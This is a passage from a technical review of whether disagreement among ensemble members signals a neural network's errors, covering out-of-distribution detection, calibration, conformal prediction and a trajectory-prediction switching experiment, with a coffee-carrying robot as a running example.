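Abe and colleagues conclude that this is also a reason not to treat ensemble members as true samples from the Bayesian posterior. They show that in exact Bayesian inference, the variance stays higher on unfamiliar inputs even after controlling for observation noise.

An ensemble and a single larger network also performed similarly on shifted images. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.21 on a shifted set, and their image-by-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the shifted ones. Abe and colleagues also collected well over 200 existing networks and found that accuracy on familiar images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they combined different designs. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as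 a reliable way to improve a network, but found no reason beyond convenience and cost to prefer one to a single network that performs equally well.

### New classes

Abe and colleagues' test may have put disagreement at a disadvantage, because a single network's own uncertainty is a sensible guide when the classes are familiar. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used new classes instead. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine other datasets, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to plants and animals, medical images and random noise.

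Disagreement, measured as mutual information, did worse than the entropy of one network. Averaged over the nine sets, its AUROC was 0.835, against 0.860 for the single network, and its FPR@95 was 79%, against 62%. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, its FPR@95 was 90%, against 59%. The ensemble's total entropy did better than the single network's, with an AUROC of 0.882, but the members' average entropy, which excludes disagreement, reached 0.881.

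Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to a trade-off in the formula for mutual information, because the entropy of the average prediction has a maximum. With two classes the maximum is 1 bit, so if the members' average entropy is 0.9 bits, their disagreement can be at most 0.1 bits. Members therefore have to contradict each other confidently for disagreement to be high. If each member is unsure about an unfamiliar image, as it should be, disagreement is low. The maximum is higher with 200 classes, but measured disagreement was still low on the unfamiliar images with the highest average entropy.

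The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best of all the scores. Its images show new classes and were deliberately selected because a trained network had classified them confidently. This result matters for a robot because its own reported uncertainty cannot catch confident mistakes. But such images are rare in an ordinary mixture.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the advantage of ensembles over single networks to averaging rather than disagreement. Each network is a mediocre detector of unfamiliar images, but the five make different detection mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. They predicted that averaging would also improve a score that works better on a single network. They tried *energy*, which is computed from a network's raw outputs before their conversion to probabilities. Its AUROC rose from 0.886 for one network to 0.902 for the average of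 five, the best result in the comparison.

Disagreement does better in some settings. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) classify small satellite images with spiking networks, which pass binary pulses between their units. On one unfamiliar set of aerial images, the mutual information of five separately trained networks had an AUROC of 0.952. The highest class probability scored 0.895 for a single network and 0.948 for the ensemble's average. With another network design, mutual information and the averaged probability tied at 0.918, still ahead of a single network. These results suggest that Xia and Bouganis were right to limit their claim to convolutional networks at ImageNet's scale.

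All these comparisons are between disagreement and a classifier's confidence. A robot network that outputs a movement in centimetres has no class probabilities, so unless it also estimates a variance, disagreement may be the only uncertainty score available, even if a classifier does not need it.

### Counting shared errors

AUROC measures whether scores are higher on foreign images, not how often members make the same mistake. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) counted shared mistakes directly in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. Their *average wrong agreement* is the share of cases in which two networks give the same wrong answer. *Average wrong disagreement* is the share in which both are wrong but give different answers. If the picture shows a dog, "cat" and "cat" is a wrong agreement, and "horse" and "cat" is a wrong disagreement.

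They split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on each half. Under suitable training settings the copies end up in the same valley of the loss function, so that any weights on the straight line between them also give a low loss. Hepburn and colleagues made one kind of ensemble from networks along that line. They made the other kind from networks that started at different random weights. These are their results for a ResNet, a common image classifier:

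| | Same valley | Different random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, same answer | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Wrong, different answers | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Accuracy of averaged predictions | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Networks from the same valley made the same mistake almost twice as often as networks from different starts. The same-valley networks were also less accurate, which raises every kind of joint error, so a fairer comparison uses only the cases where both networks were wrong. In those cases, the answers matched 81% of the time for the same valley and 56% for different starts. If the wrong answers were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would match about 11% of the time.

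Even with independent starting weights, more than half of the joint mistakes were identical, and a robot that compared the two answers would have missed them. The probabilities behind the answers may still have differed. The shift in this study was between the halves of the training data, and the test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The figures therefore show how common shared errors are on fairly familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones.

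### What makes the members differ

If members agree too much, an engineer can try to make them differ more. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this. Their five ensemble members shared a frozen image network, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and differed only in their last two layers.

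The disagreement score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class. It is 1 when all members make identical predictions and 5 when five members are each certain of a different class. The table shows how well this score separated ImageNet from two other datasets, along with accuracy on ImageNet.

| What differs between members | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages | Accuracy |
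|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 0.592 | 0.589 | 85.5% |
| Seeds and training settings | 0.926 | 0.889 | 85.5% |
| Reward for disagreeing on separate unlabelled images | 0.971 | 0.939 | 85.2% |
| Reward for disagreeing on hard training images | 0.977 | 0.941 | 82.9% |
| One network, highest class probability | 0.958 | 0.909 | 85.4% |

When ensemble members differed only in their random seeds, disagreement was barely better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Xia and Bouganis's test, where members shared no layers, the AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.82. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scores and training classes, but it fits the theoretical argument that members with a shared encoder can only disagree about information the encoder keeps. Varying training settings, such as the learning rate, greatly improved detection without reducing accuracy, but a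 single network's confidence still detected unfamiliar inputs better.

The reward for disagreement is an extra term in the training loss. Let ŷ be the class that one member prefers, and let p and q be the probabilities that this member and another give it. The term is

$$-\log\big(p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big)$$

The term is 1.71 if both probabilities are 0.9 and 0.20 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, so training pushes the members to disagree. Earlier versions applied it to unlabelled images from outside the training set. Rubinstein and colleagues apply it to the training images instead, giving more weight to images on which the ensemble's current error is higher, so that the members disagree mainly on hard images.

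Both versions beat the single network, but only by about 0.01 to 0.03. Most of that gain came with the separate unlabelled images, and accuracy barely fell. In other cases, accuracy can collapse. To detect corrupted versions of familiar images, Rubinstein and colleagues chose an ensemble whose five members gave five different answers to practically every image, including familiar ones. It detected slight corruption better than any alternative, with an AUROC of 0.681, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 1%. A robot could use such an ensemble as a separate alarm but not to choose its actions.

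The depth at which members separate also matters. When Rubinstein and colleagues gave each member one layer of its own instead of two, the AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 0.977 to 0.964. They suggest this is because training a single linear layer is a convex problem, so the members tend to reach similar weights wherever they start.

Anumasa and colleagues isolated the effect of a similar reward more cleanly. They attached five small output heads to each of three frozen networks and trained the heads with and without a term that rewards disagreement on blurred copies of the training images. They chose blur because it already made separately trained networks disagree, with mutual information rising from 0.023 on clear images to 0.288 under heavy blur. The extra term raised the AUROC of mutual information by between 0.004 and 0.027 on every foreign set, and accuracy hardly changed. But a robot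 has to use some threshold, so better overall ranking does not guarantee a better alarm, and FPR@95 improved on some sets and got worse on others. On satellite images of land types similar to the training classes, it worsened from 36% to 39% for one of the two network designs.

### Ensembles that start from one language model

Models are now normally pre-trained, and researchers have studied how pre-training affects ensembles of *reward models*. A reward model scores texts and is trained on people's choices between pairs of texts. A robot that learns its owner's preferences from comparisons between pairs of movements uses the same kind of model.

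Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built each ensemble member from a copy of the same pre-trained language model. For each member, they replaced the last layer with a random one, then fine-tuned the whole network on a separately drawn random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice. All layers except the last therefore started out identical across members.

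Training only a small set of added weights for each member, on top of a shared language model, does not seem to make the members different enough. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates from such an ensemble and suggests that its members are too alike. It says that Gleave and Irving, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), saw similar problems with other ways of fine-tuning. To make the members differ more, it adds a training term that rewards them for having added weights that are not combinations of each other's. The suggestion that the members are too alike fits Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements of how much disagreement shared training removes.

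Another experiment appears to contradict this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one frozen language model, Google's Gemma-2B-IT, and found that they disagreed substantially. The variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets.

But variance in reward scores can overstate how much the members disagree. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores has no effect on training, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out. Suppose one member scores two answers 6 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 0. The variance on each answer is 4, yet the members agree on which answer is better and by how much. Some of the disagreement among the Gemma heads could be harmless in this way. An engineer can avoid the problem by computing the variance of the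 difference between two options' scores instead of the variance of each score.

*RewardUQ* also keeps members different by penalizing each head for moving away from its random starting weights. This preserves disagreement but makes the spread depend even more on those weights, so the size of the disagreement score needs to be checked against actual errors. More spread also doesn't imply fewer shared errors. Testing that would require counting how often reward models agree on a wrong answer, as Hepburn and colleagues did for image classifiers.

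### Is "unfamiliar" the right thing to detect?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better ensembles won't solve the problem, because training a network to tell familiar classes apart doesn't push it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. Larger networks have more features, but even a very large one, pre-trained on internet-scale data, could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of unfamiliar images. A linear classifier given labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have, still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC.

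Li and colleagues also object that uncertainty about the right label differs from uncertainty about where an input came from. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mug and a lamp is ordinary, but a classifier that must choose one label will be unsure because several fit. When they compared such familiar photographs with photographs of new classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

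For ensembles, they also argue that as familiar data accumulate without limit, the set of plausible weights shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies them. In a small experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs did get worse as the training set grew.

This last argument is weaker than it seems because it relies on the assumption that enough familiar data would determine the weights completely. In the desk-lamp example, a million more scenes with the laptop and the lamp together would not change the members' disagreement about a laptop in the dark. A frozen network with one trainable layer also has far fewer undetermined directions than a set of full networks, so the experiment may overstate the effect for deep ensembles. The overlap between cats and dogs is a stronger objection,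 because disagreement can't recover a distinction that every member has discarded.

Li and colleagues also ask whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is desirable. Engineers design image networks so that harmless changes, such as moving an object sideways, do not affect the answer. If a network handles an octopus-shaped mug correctly, flagging the mug as unfamiliar penalizes the network for doing what it was designed to do. Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of outside images, its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. They prefer adding an "anything else" class, but this works only if the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as its classes, and cups and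 skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

A defender of disagreement can accept nearly all of this and argue instead that a robot needs warning of its own mistakes, not of scenes from a different distribution. By that standard, some of the benchmark failures are not failures. High uncertainty about a cluttered but ordinary desk is a reason for care, and low uncertainty about an octopus mug is appropriate when the robot carries it correctly. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity supports this reading because the minimum error it guarantees applies in familiar and unfamiliar scenes alike.

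The defence works well for covariate shifts, where a correct answer is available to the network. It doesn't help with new classes, because a network that confidently labels a dog as a cat is wrong, and low disagreement hides the error. It also removes the middle step from Bobu and Peng's inference, which goes from disagreement to an unfamiliar input and then to a missing feature. If disagreement is instead evidence of error, the error might come from a missing feature, but it might equally come from too few examples or, as Abe and colleagues' comparison with a larger network suggests, from a network that is too small.

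## Calibration studies: what a disagreement score of a given size means

If disagreement is evidence of error, a robot also needs to know how much error a given score implies. The benchmark figures don't measure this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the cup robot estimates the spill risks of three deliveries at 1%, 2% and 3%, when the true risks are 10%, 40% and 90%. The ranking is correct, so the owner knows which delivery to watch first. But if the robot is set to stop when its estimate exceeds 5%, it won't stop for any of the three.

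*Calibration* is the match between stated uncertainty and the observed frequency or size of errors. An uncertainty score can be well calibrated without ranking cases correctly by their risk of error, and vice versa. For example, a robot that states 80% confidence on every delivery and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help predict which deliveries will fail.

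### Two measures of calibration

For predictions among classes, the usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). You sort the predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer. In each bin b you compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

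$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert$$

For a continuous output such as a height in centimetres, the corresponding measure is *interval coverage*. If a model predicts a mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its errors are Gaussian, its 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, and it should be about 95%. If it is 70%, the intervals are too narrow.

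Both measures are averages over many cases and need the correct answers, so a robot can't compute them for the scene in front of it.

### Averaging makes an ensemble less confident

Suppose five members predict whether the coffee will spill. Each is right 80% of the time, always gives its own answer a probability of 0.8, and makes its errors independently of the others. Every member is perfectly calibrated. The ensemble averages the five probabilities, so its answer is the majority's, and its confidence depends on how the members split:

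| Votes | How often | Averaged confidence | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 0.56 | 80.0% |
| All cases | 100% | 0.69 | 94.2% |

The majority is right 94.2% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 69%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. A closer vote does mean a higher risk of error, but the ensemble's estimates of that risk are much too high on average. After a vote of 4 to 1, the estimated chance of error is 32%, while the actual chance is 1.5%.

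If the five members instead make identical errors, they always vote the same way. Accuracy and confidence are then both 80%, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but its disagreement is always zero and averaging has no benefit.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that this trade-off is general. No member can give the ensemble's answer a higher probability than it gives its own top answer, so the ensemble's confidence is at most the members' average confidence. If average confidence matches accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble is underconfident.

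Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the size of the effect for two classes. Let y be 1 if the coffee spills and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of a spill. Their score is the average squared error minus the squared error that the model's own probabilities imply:

$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb E\big[(y-p)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

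It is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, and D for the variance of the members' probabilities, their result for the averaged prediction is

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{DC}(p_m)-2\,\mathbb E[D]$$

Averaging therefore lowers the score by exactly twice the average disagreement. In the spill example, the members' scores are zero and the average of D is 0.046, so the ensemble's score is −0.092. When members are overconfident, their scores are positive, so the same subtraction helps.

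Ensembles got a reputation for good calibration because single networks are often overconfident, and averaging corrects some of that. Rahaman and Thiery separated the two effects on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To recalibrate a network, they used *temperature scaling*, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature τ below 1 makes predictions more confident. At τ = 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.68 in a two-class problem becomes 0.82. They chose τ using held-out labelled images.

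| | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Average first, recalibrate afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4 |

Averaging well-calibrated networks produced an underconfident ensemble, with calibration about six times worse than that of the individual networks. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result corrects this without changing the accuracy. Wu and Gales found the same underconfidence in ensembles of three other network designs on CIFAR-100. They also tried fitting a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 1.8 to 1.2 points for one design but did not help for another.

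Rahaman and Thiery report that recalibrating the ensemble's average prediction also improves the detection of unfamiliar images. With recalibration, the median entropy was 0.52 higher on classes the networks had never seen than on familiar ones, compared with 0.36 higher for the plain ensemble. This is weak evidence of better detection, because the gap between medians depends on the scale of the scores, which the temperature used in recalibration changes.

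### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

An ensemble that is underconfident on familiar inputs can be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Suppose an ensemble whose members make identical errors is tested on unusual mugs. Their accuracy falls to 60%, but each member still assigns its answer a probability of 0.8. The ensemble is overconfident by 20 points, even though its disagreement is zero.

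Independent errors offer some protection. If each of the five independent members is right only 60% of the time, they split more often, and the averaged confidence falls to 62%. The majority is right 68% of the time, so the ensemble is still slightly underconfident. But suppose the mugs are misleading, and each member is right only 40% of the time. The votes split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 exactly as often as before, because swapping the two answers doesn't change the size of a majority. Confidence is still 62%, but the majority is right only 32% of the time. The same disagreement score can therefore accompany very different error rates, and the robot needs labels to tell which case it is in.

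Rahaman and Thiery measured how calibration changes with distance from the training data. They trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a separately trained network to measure how far each test image was from its nearest training image. The entropy of the ensembles' predictions rose with distance, as it should, but errors rose faster, so the predictions became more overconfident.

However, a recalibrated ensemble can stay well calibrated under a mild shift. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, the networks had trained on blends of pairs of images, which tends to make them underconfident, and the test images had added noise. The plain ensemble had an expected calibration error of 15.1 points, more than twice that of its members. Fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions reduced it to 1.7 points.

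### Intervals for continuous outputs

For a continuous output, the total variance is the members' average noise variance plus D, the variance of their means. Intervals built from D alone are too narrow whenever the data are noisy. If three members have means of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres and an average noise variance of 4, the 95% interval from the total variance is 10 ± 4.2 centimetres. The interval from D alone is 10 ± 1.6 centimetres, and if the total variance is correct, it contains the true value only about 54% of the time.

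Disagreement can be too small to reflect an ensemble's errors even when the data has no noise. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car, in place of a slow physical simulation. The simulation always gives the same answer for the same car, so they had no noise to estimate and built the ensemble's intervals from disagreement alone. On new cars of the same body style as the training cars, the 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values.

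The usual repair is to multiply every standard deviation by a constant, fitted on held-out examples with known errors e_i:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

If the robot predicts a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for each of four held-out deliveries, and its errors are 1, 1, 3 and 5 centimetres, the scaling factor is s = √((1² + 1² + 3² + 5²)/4) = 3. The robot then multiplies each standard deviation it predicts by 3. Tangsali and colleagues fitted one such factor for each of the four predicted quantities on 100 held-out cars. The factors for the ensemble were between 2.6 and 3.4, and coverage on other cars of the same style rose to 95.4%.

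They then applied the same factors to two body styles absent from the training data, and coverage was 94.7% on both. This is good evidence that a scale set on familiar inputs can transfer to unfamiliar ones. But on estate cars, which differed more from the training cars, the typical pressure error grew by 35% and the ensemble's spread by only 11%. Coverage probably held up because it averages over all four quantities and counts a large miss the same as a small one.

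A constant factor can't fix spread that grows too slowly as scenes become less familiar, because it multiplies the spread by the same amount in every scene. Tangsali and colleagues saw this more clearly with two other uncertainty methods on a dataset of aircraft wings, but they did not test the ensemble on that dataset. One method puts a Gaussian process on top of a single network, and the other switches random units off during prediction. After rescaling, typical errors should have been about one predicted standard deviation. At wing angles outside the training range, they were 4.7 predicted standard deviations for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for the other method.

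The desk-lamp example shows why this can happen. The error was 0.5 and the spread 0.07, and nothing linked the two. Even if calibration on familiar scenes had multiplied the spread by 3, to 0.21, the error would still be 2.4 standard deviations, outside the 95% interval.

The scale also depends on which quantity the robot computes. Predicting the total drag on a car means adding up pressure and friction over its whole surface. If the uncertainties at different points are treated as independent, much of the error seems to cancel in the sum. Tangsali and colleagues computed the drag separately for each of the five members and took the spread of the results, which was on average 15 to 22 times larger than the spread obtained by assuming independence. A member whose prediction is too high at one point is apparently often too high at many others. A robot that adds up predicted risk along a path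 should likewise total the risk for each member before comparing members.

### Small ensembles give noisy scores

Five members are only a small sample of all the networks that training could have produced. If their outputs at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, the relative standard deviation of the variance estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

The relative error of the variance estimated from an ensemble is about 71% with five members and 141% with two. In about 95% of cases, the variance estimated from five members lies between 12% and 279% of the true variance. With two members, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time. The standard deviation is less noisy, and Tangsali and colleagues put its relative error at about 35% for five members. You would need 201 members to get the relative error of the variance down to 10%.

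The noise affects how scenes are ranked as well as the size of their scores. Suppose the true variance in an unfamiliar scene is twice that in a familiar one, and the sampling errors in the two scenes are independent. An ensemble of five networks then gives the unfamiliar scene the higher score only 74% of the time, and an ensemble of two only 61% of the time. A benchmark AUROC in that range may therefore be low partly because the ensemble is small.

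Rescaling on held-out examples corrects the average size of the spread but does not remove this noise. Averaging D over many outputs, such as every joint of the arm, can reduce it if the sampling errors at those outputs are not all alike.

### When average disagreement equals average error

So far, the size of a score has meant little without labelled examples, but Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found an apparent exception in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different answers on unlabelled test images. This *disagreement rate* was close to the error rate, though it could have been anywhere from zero, if the networks made identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times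 the disagreement rate, even for networks that were wrong on half of the images.

They also proved that error equals disagreement, averaged over inputs, if the ensemble of all networks from this training procedure is *class-wise calibrated*. This means that among all inputs for which a share q of the networks choose class k, class k is correct for the same share q. For a given input, let q_k be the share of networks that choose class k, and let y be the correct class. Two random networks agree with probability Σq_k², and a random network is right with probability q_y. If the ensemble is calibrated, these two probabilities have the same average over inputs, so accuracy equals agreement.

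For example, suppose that on every delivery 80% of the networks predict a spill and 20% do not. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the coffee spills on 80% of these deliveries, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The disagreement rate stays at 32% however often the coffee spills, but the error rate is 20% if it spills every time and 50% if it spills half the time.

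Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The calibration condition has to hold on the new data, but checking that requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles are less calibrated where their members disagree more, even on familiar data, so the condition tends to fail where the estimate would be most useful.

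They also show that the theorem doesn't need an ensemble. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the averaged model predicts for itself, so the same result holds for a single network that outputs probabilities. The disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. The networks in the spill example could disagree because spills are partly random or because there was too little training data, and the rate would be 32% either way.

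Later evidence supports the method more than it supports the explanation for why the method works. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The calibration condition clearly failed on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, and failed by more on RxRx1, a set of microscope images from different experimental batches. A method based on agreement between models still ranked the models by accuracy very well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1 (1 is a perfect ordering and −1 a reversed one). Ranking models is easier than estimating their error rates, and it evidently does not need calibration.

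The same method failed badly on other data. The rank correlation was −0.64 on tissue images from different hospitals and −0.53 on chest X-rays of ill women, so an engineer who chose models by agreement would have tended to pick the worse ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results on underrepresented groups to shortcuts in the training data. In one photograph collection, for example, most blond people were women, and models confidently classified blond men as not blond. The cup robot made the same kind of error when it relied on the desk lamp.

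These results all concern whole datasets, and none of them implies that the robot is wrong on the particular inputs where its networks disagree. In a problem with two classes, the equality between disagreement rate and error rate also means that the networks make some errors without disagreeing. Whenever two networks disagree, exactly one is wrong, so if two equally accurate networks disagree on 10 of 100 deliveries, each is wrong on 5 of those 10. For each network's error rate to equal the 10% disagreement rate, both must also be wrong on the same 5 other deliveries, so half of each network's errors occur without disagreement. An engineer could use the 10% to judge whether the robot is good enough for a new house, but a robot that stopped only at disagreements would not prevent the spills on those 5 deliveries.

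### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any uncertainty score, even a poor one, into intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate, without requiring Gaussian errors. Tangsali and colleagues write in their review of methods that it does require that the held-out and new examples can be treated as draws from the same distribution. Strictly, the examples need only be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

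Suppose the cup robot should give intervals that contain the right height on at least 80% of deliveries. The engineer first sets aside nine deliveries that played no part in training. For each one she divides the size of the error by the ensemble's standard deviation and sorts the nine ratios:

0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 4.0

With n held-out deliveries and a coverage target of 1 − α, she takes the ratio at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth ratio is 2.6. On each new delivery, the robot reports the ensemble's mean plus or minus 2.6 standard deviations.

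If the members output 9, 10 and 11 centimetres, their standard deviation is 0.82, and the interval runs from 7.9 to 12.1. If they output 4, 10 and 16, the interval runs from −2.7 to 22.7, which is too wide to be useful for carrying coffee but does show that the estimate is uncertain.

If the new delivery is exchangeable with the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the interval contains the right height. Nine deliveries can't support a guarantee above 90%, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

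The engineer can also calibrate an alarm this way, without labels. She records the disagreement on 19 familiar deliveries and sets the threshold at the highest value. Another familiar delivery has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. This bounds the false alarms on familiar scenes, but she still doesn't know how many unfamiliar scenes will set off the alarm.

The coverage guarantee doesn't show that the disagreement score is informative either. If the robot replaced its standard deviations with random positive numbers, coverage would still be at least 80%, but the wide intervals would fall on the wrong deliveries. The guarantee is also an average over deliveries. If laptops appear on 5% of them, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the intervals are wrong for every laptop.

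When the robot moves to a different house, the new ratio is no longer equally likely to take each of the ten places. If the move changes the probability of any event involving the ratio by at most δ, coverage falls by at most δ, so with δ = 0.3 the guarantee drops from 80% to 50%. But the ratio is calculated from the robot's error, so the engineer can't measure δ without labels from the new house. Kirsch and Gal found the same circularity in the disagreement-equals-error result.

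The guarantee can fail when the robot gets a new owner, even if the camera images don't change. If the old owner wanted the cup at 10 centimetres and the new one wants it at 20, the robot still reports an interval from 7.9 to 12.1 centimetres, which never contains the right distance. Further training can also invalidate the guarantee, because the nine ratios describe the errors of the networks before that training.

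The engineer can restore the guarantee by collecting nine labelled deliveries for the new owner and repeating the calculation. If the robot now always aims about 10 centimetres too low, the new ratios will be much larger and the intervals much wider. The intervals will again contain the right height 80% of the time, but the robot will still aim for the old height.

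## Driving experiments with deliberately changed conditions

A home robot needs its owner to tell it the right height for the cup, but a self-driving car can check its prediction of where another vehicle will go by observing the vehicle a few seconds later. In 2021, Sun and colleagues used recorded traffic to test whether ensemble disagreement warns of bad predictions when conditions change. Bobu and Peng cite this study for the ensemble method, but the ensemble left the largest errors of the detectors compared under every change.

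### A network with a planner in reserve

The recordings came from INTERACTION, a dataset of real driving. Each example covered 40 time steps. A predictor received the first 10 and predicted one vehicle's positions over the remaining 30.

The main predictor was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step. It can pick up drivers' subtle habits, but it can also learn shortcuts, such as predicting braking only once a car's brake lights are on. The backup was a planning-based predictor, which assumes that drivers choose the path that best balances factors such as speed, smoothness and distance to other cars. Sun and colleagues chose these factors by hand and fitted their weights to the recordings. Both predictors received the vehicle's route, such as which exit it would take from a roundabout.

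For the disagreement score, they trained a deep ensemble of five LSTMs, took the most probable path from each and compared the end points (x_j, y_j):

$$D_{\text{end}}=\max\{\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_5),\ \mathrm{Var}(y_1,\dots,y_5)\}$$

If this score reached a threshold tuned on the training set, the system used the planner's prediction instead of the network's.

The experiments compared the ensemble with three other methods. The first was the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which estimates whether a vehicle's past motion looks like the training data. The second was a classifier trained to recognize bad predictions. The third was an online check, which compares the prediction with the vehicle's actual motion once some of that motion has been observed.

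Sun and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways. In the first experiment, all 1,948 training examples showed vehicles leaving a roundabout by one exit, and the test included the other exits. In the second, they trained on one map with 39,764 examples and tested on other maps. In the third, they trained on all maps and added Gaussian noise to the observed positions at test time. These are the average distances between predicted and true positions, in metres:

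| | New exits | New maps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner alone | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch on ensemble disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch on GAN discriminator | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Switch on error classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch on online check, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switch on online check, 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

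On familiar traffic, the network predicted more accurately than the planner, with errors of 0.36 to 0.53 metres against 0.72 to 0.82 metres. Switching between the two at the right moments could therefore improve predictions.

### Why 83% accuracy was not enough

With new exits, the ensemble correctly indicated 83% of the time whether the network would make a large error. But the resulting predictions had an error of 1.27 metres, compared with 0.80 metres if the system had always used the planner.

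Accuracy counts all wrong choices equally, even though some add much more error than others. Suppose the planner is always off by 0.8 metres, while the network is off by 0.5 metres on 20 predictions out of 100 and by 3.6 metres on the other 80. Wrongly keeping the network then adds 2.8 metres of error, while wrongly switching to the planner adds 0.3 metres. A detector that makes only the first mistake, on 17 of the 80 bad predictions, has an accuracy of 83% and an average error of 1.22 metres. A detector that makes only the second mistake, on 17 of the 20 good predictions, has the same accuracy but an average error of 0.79 metres.

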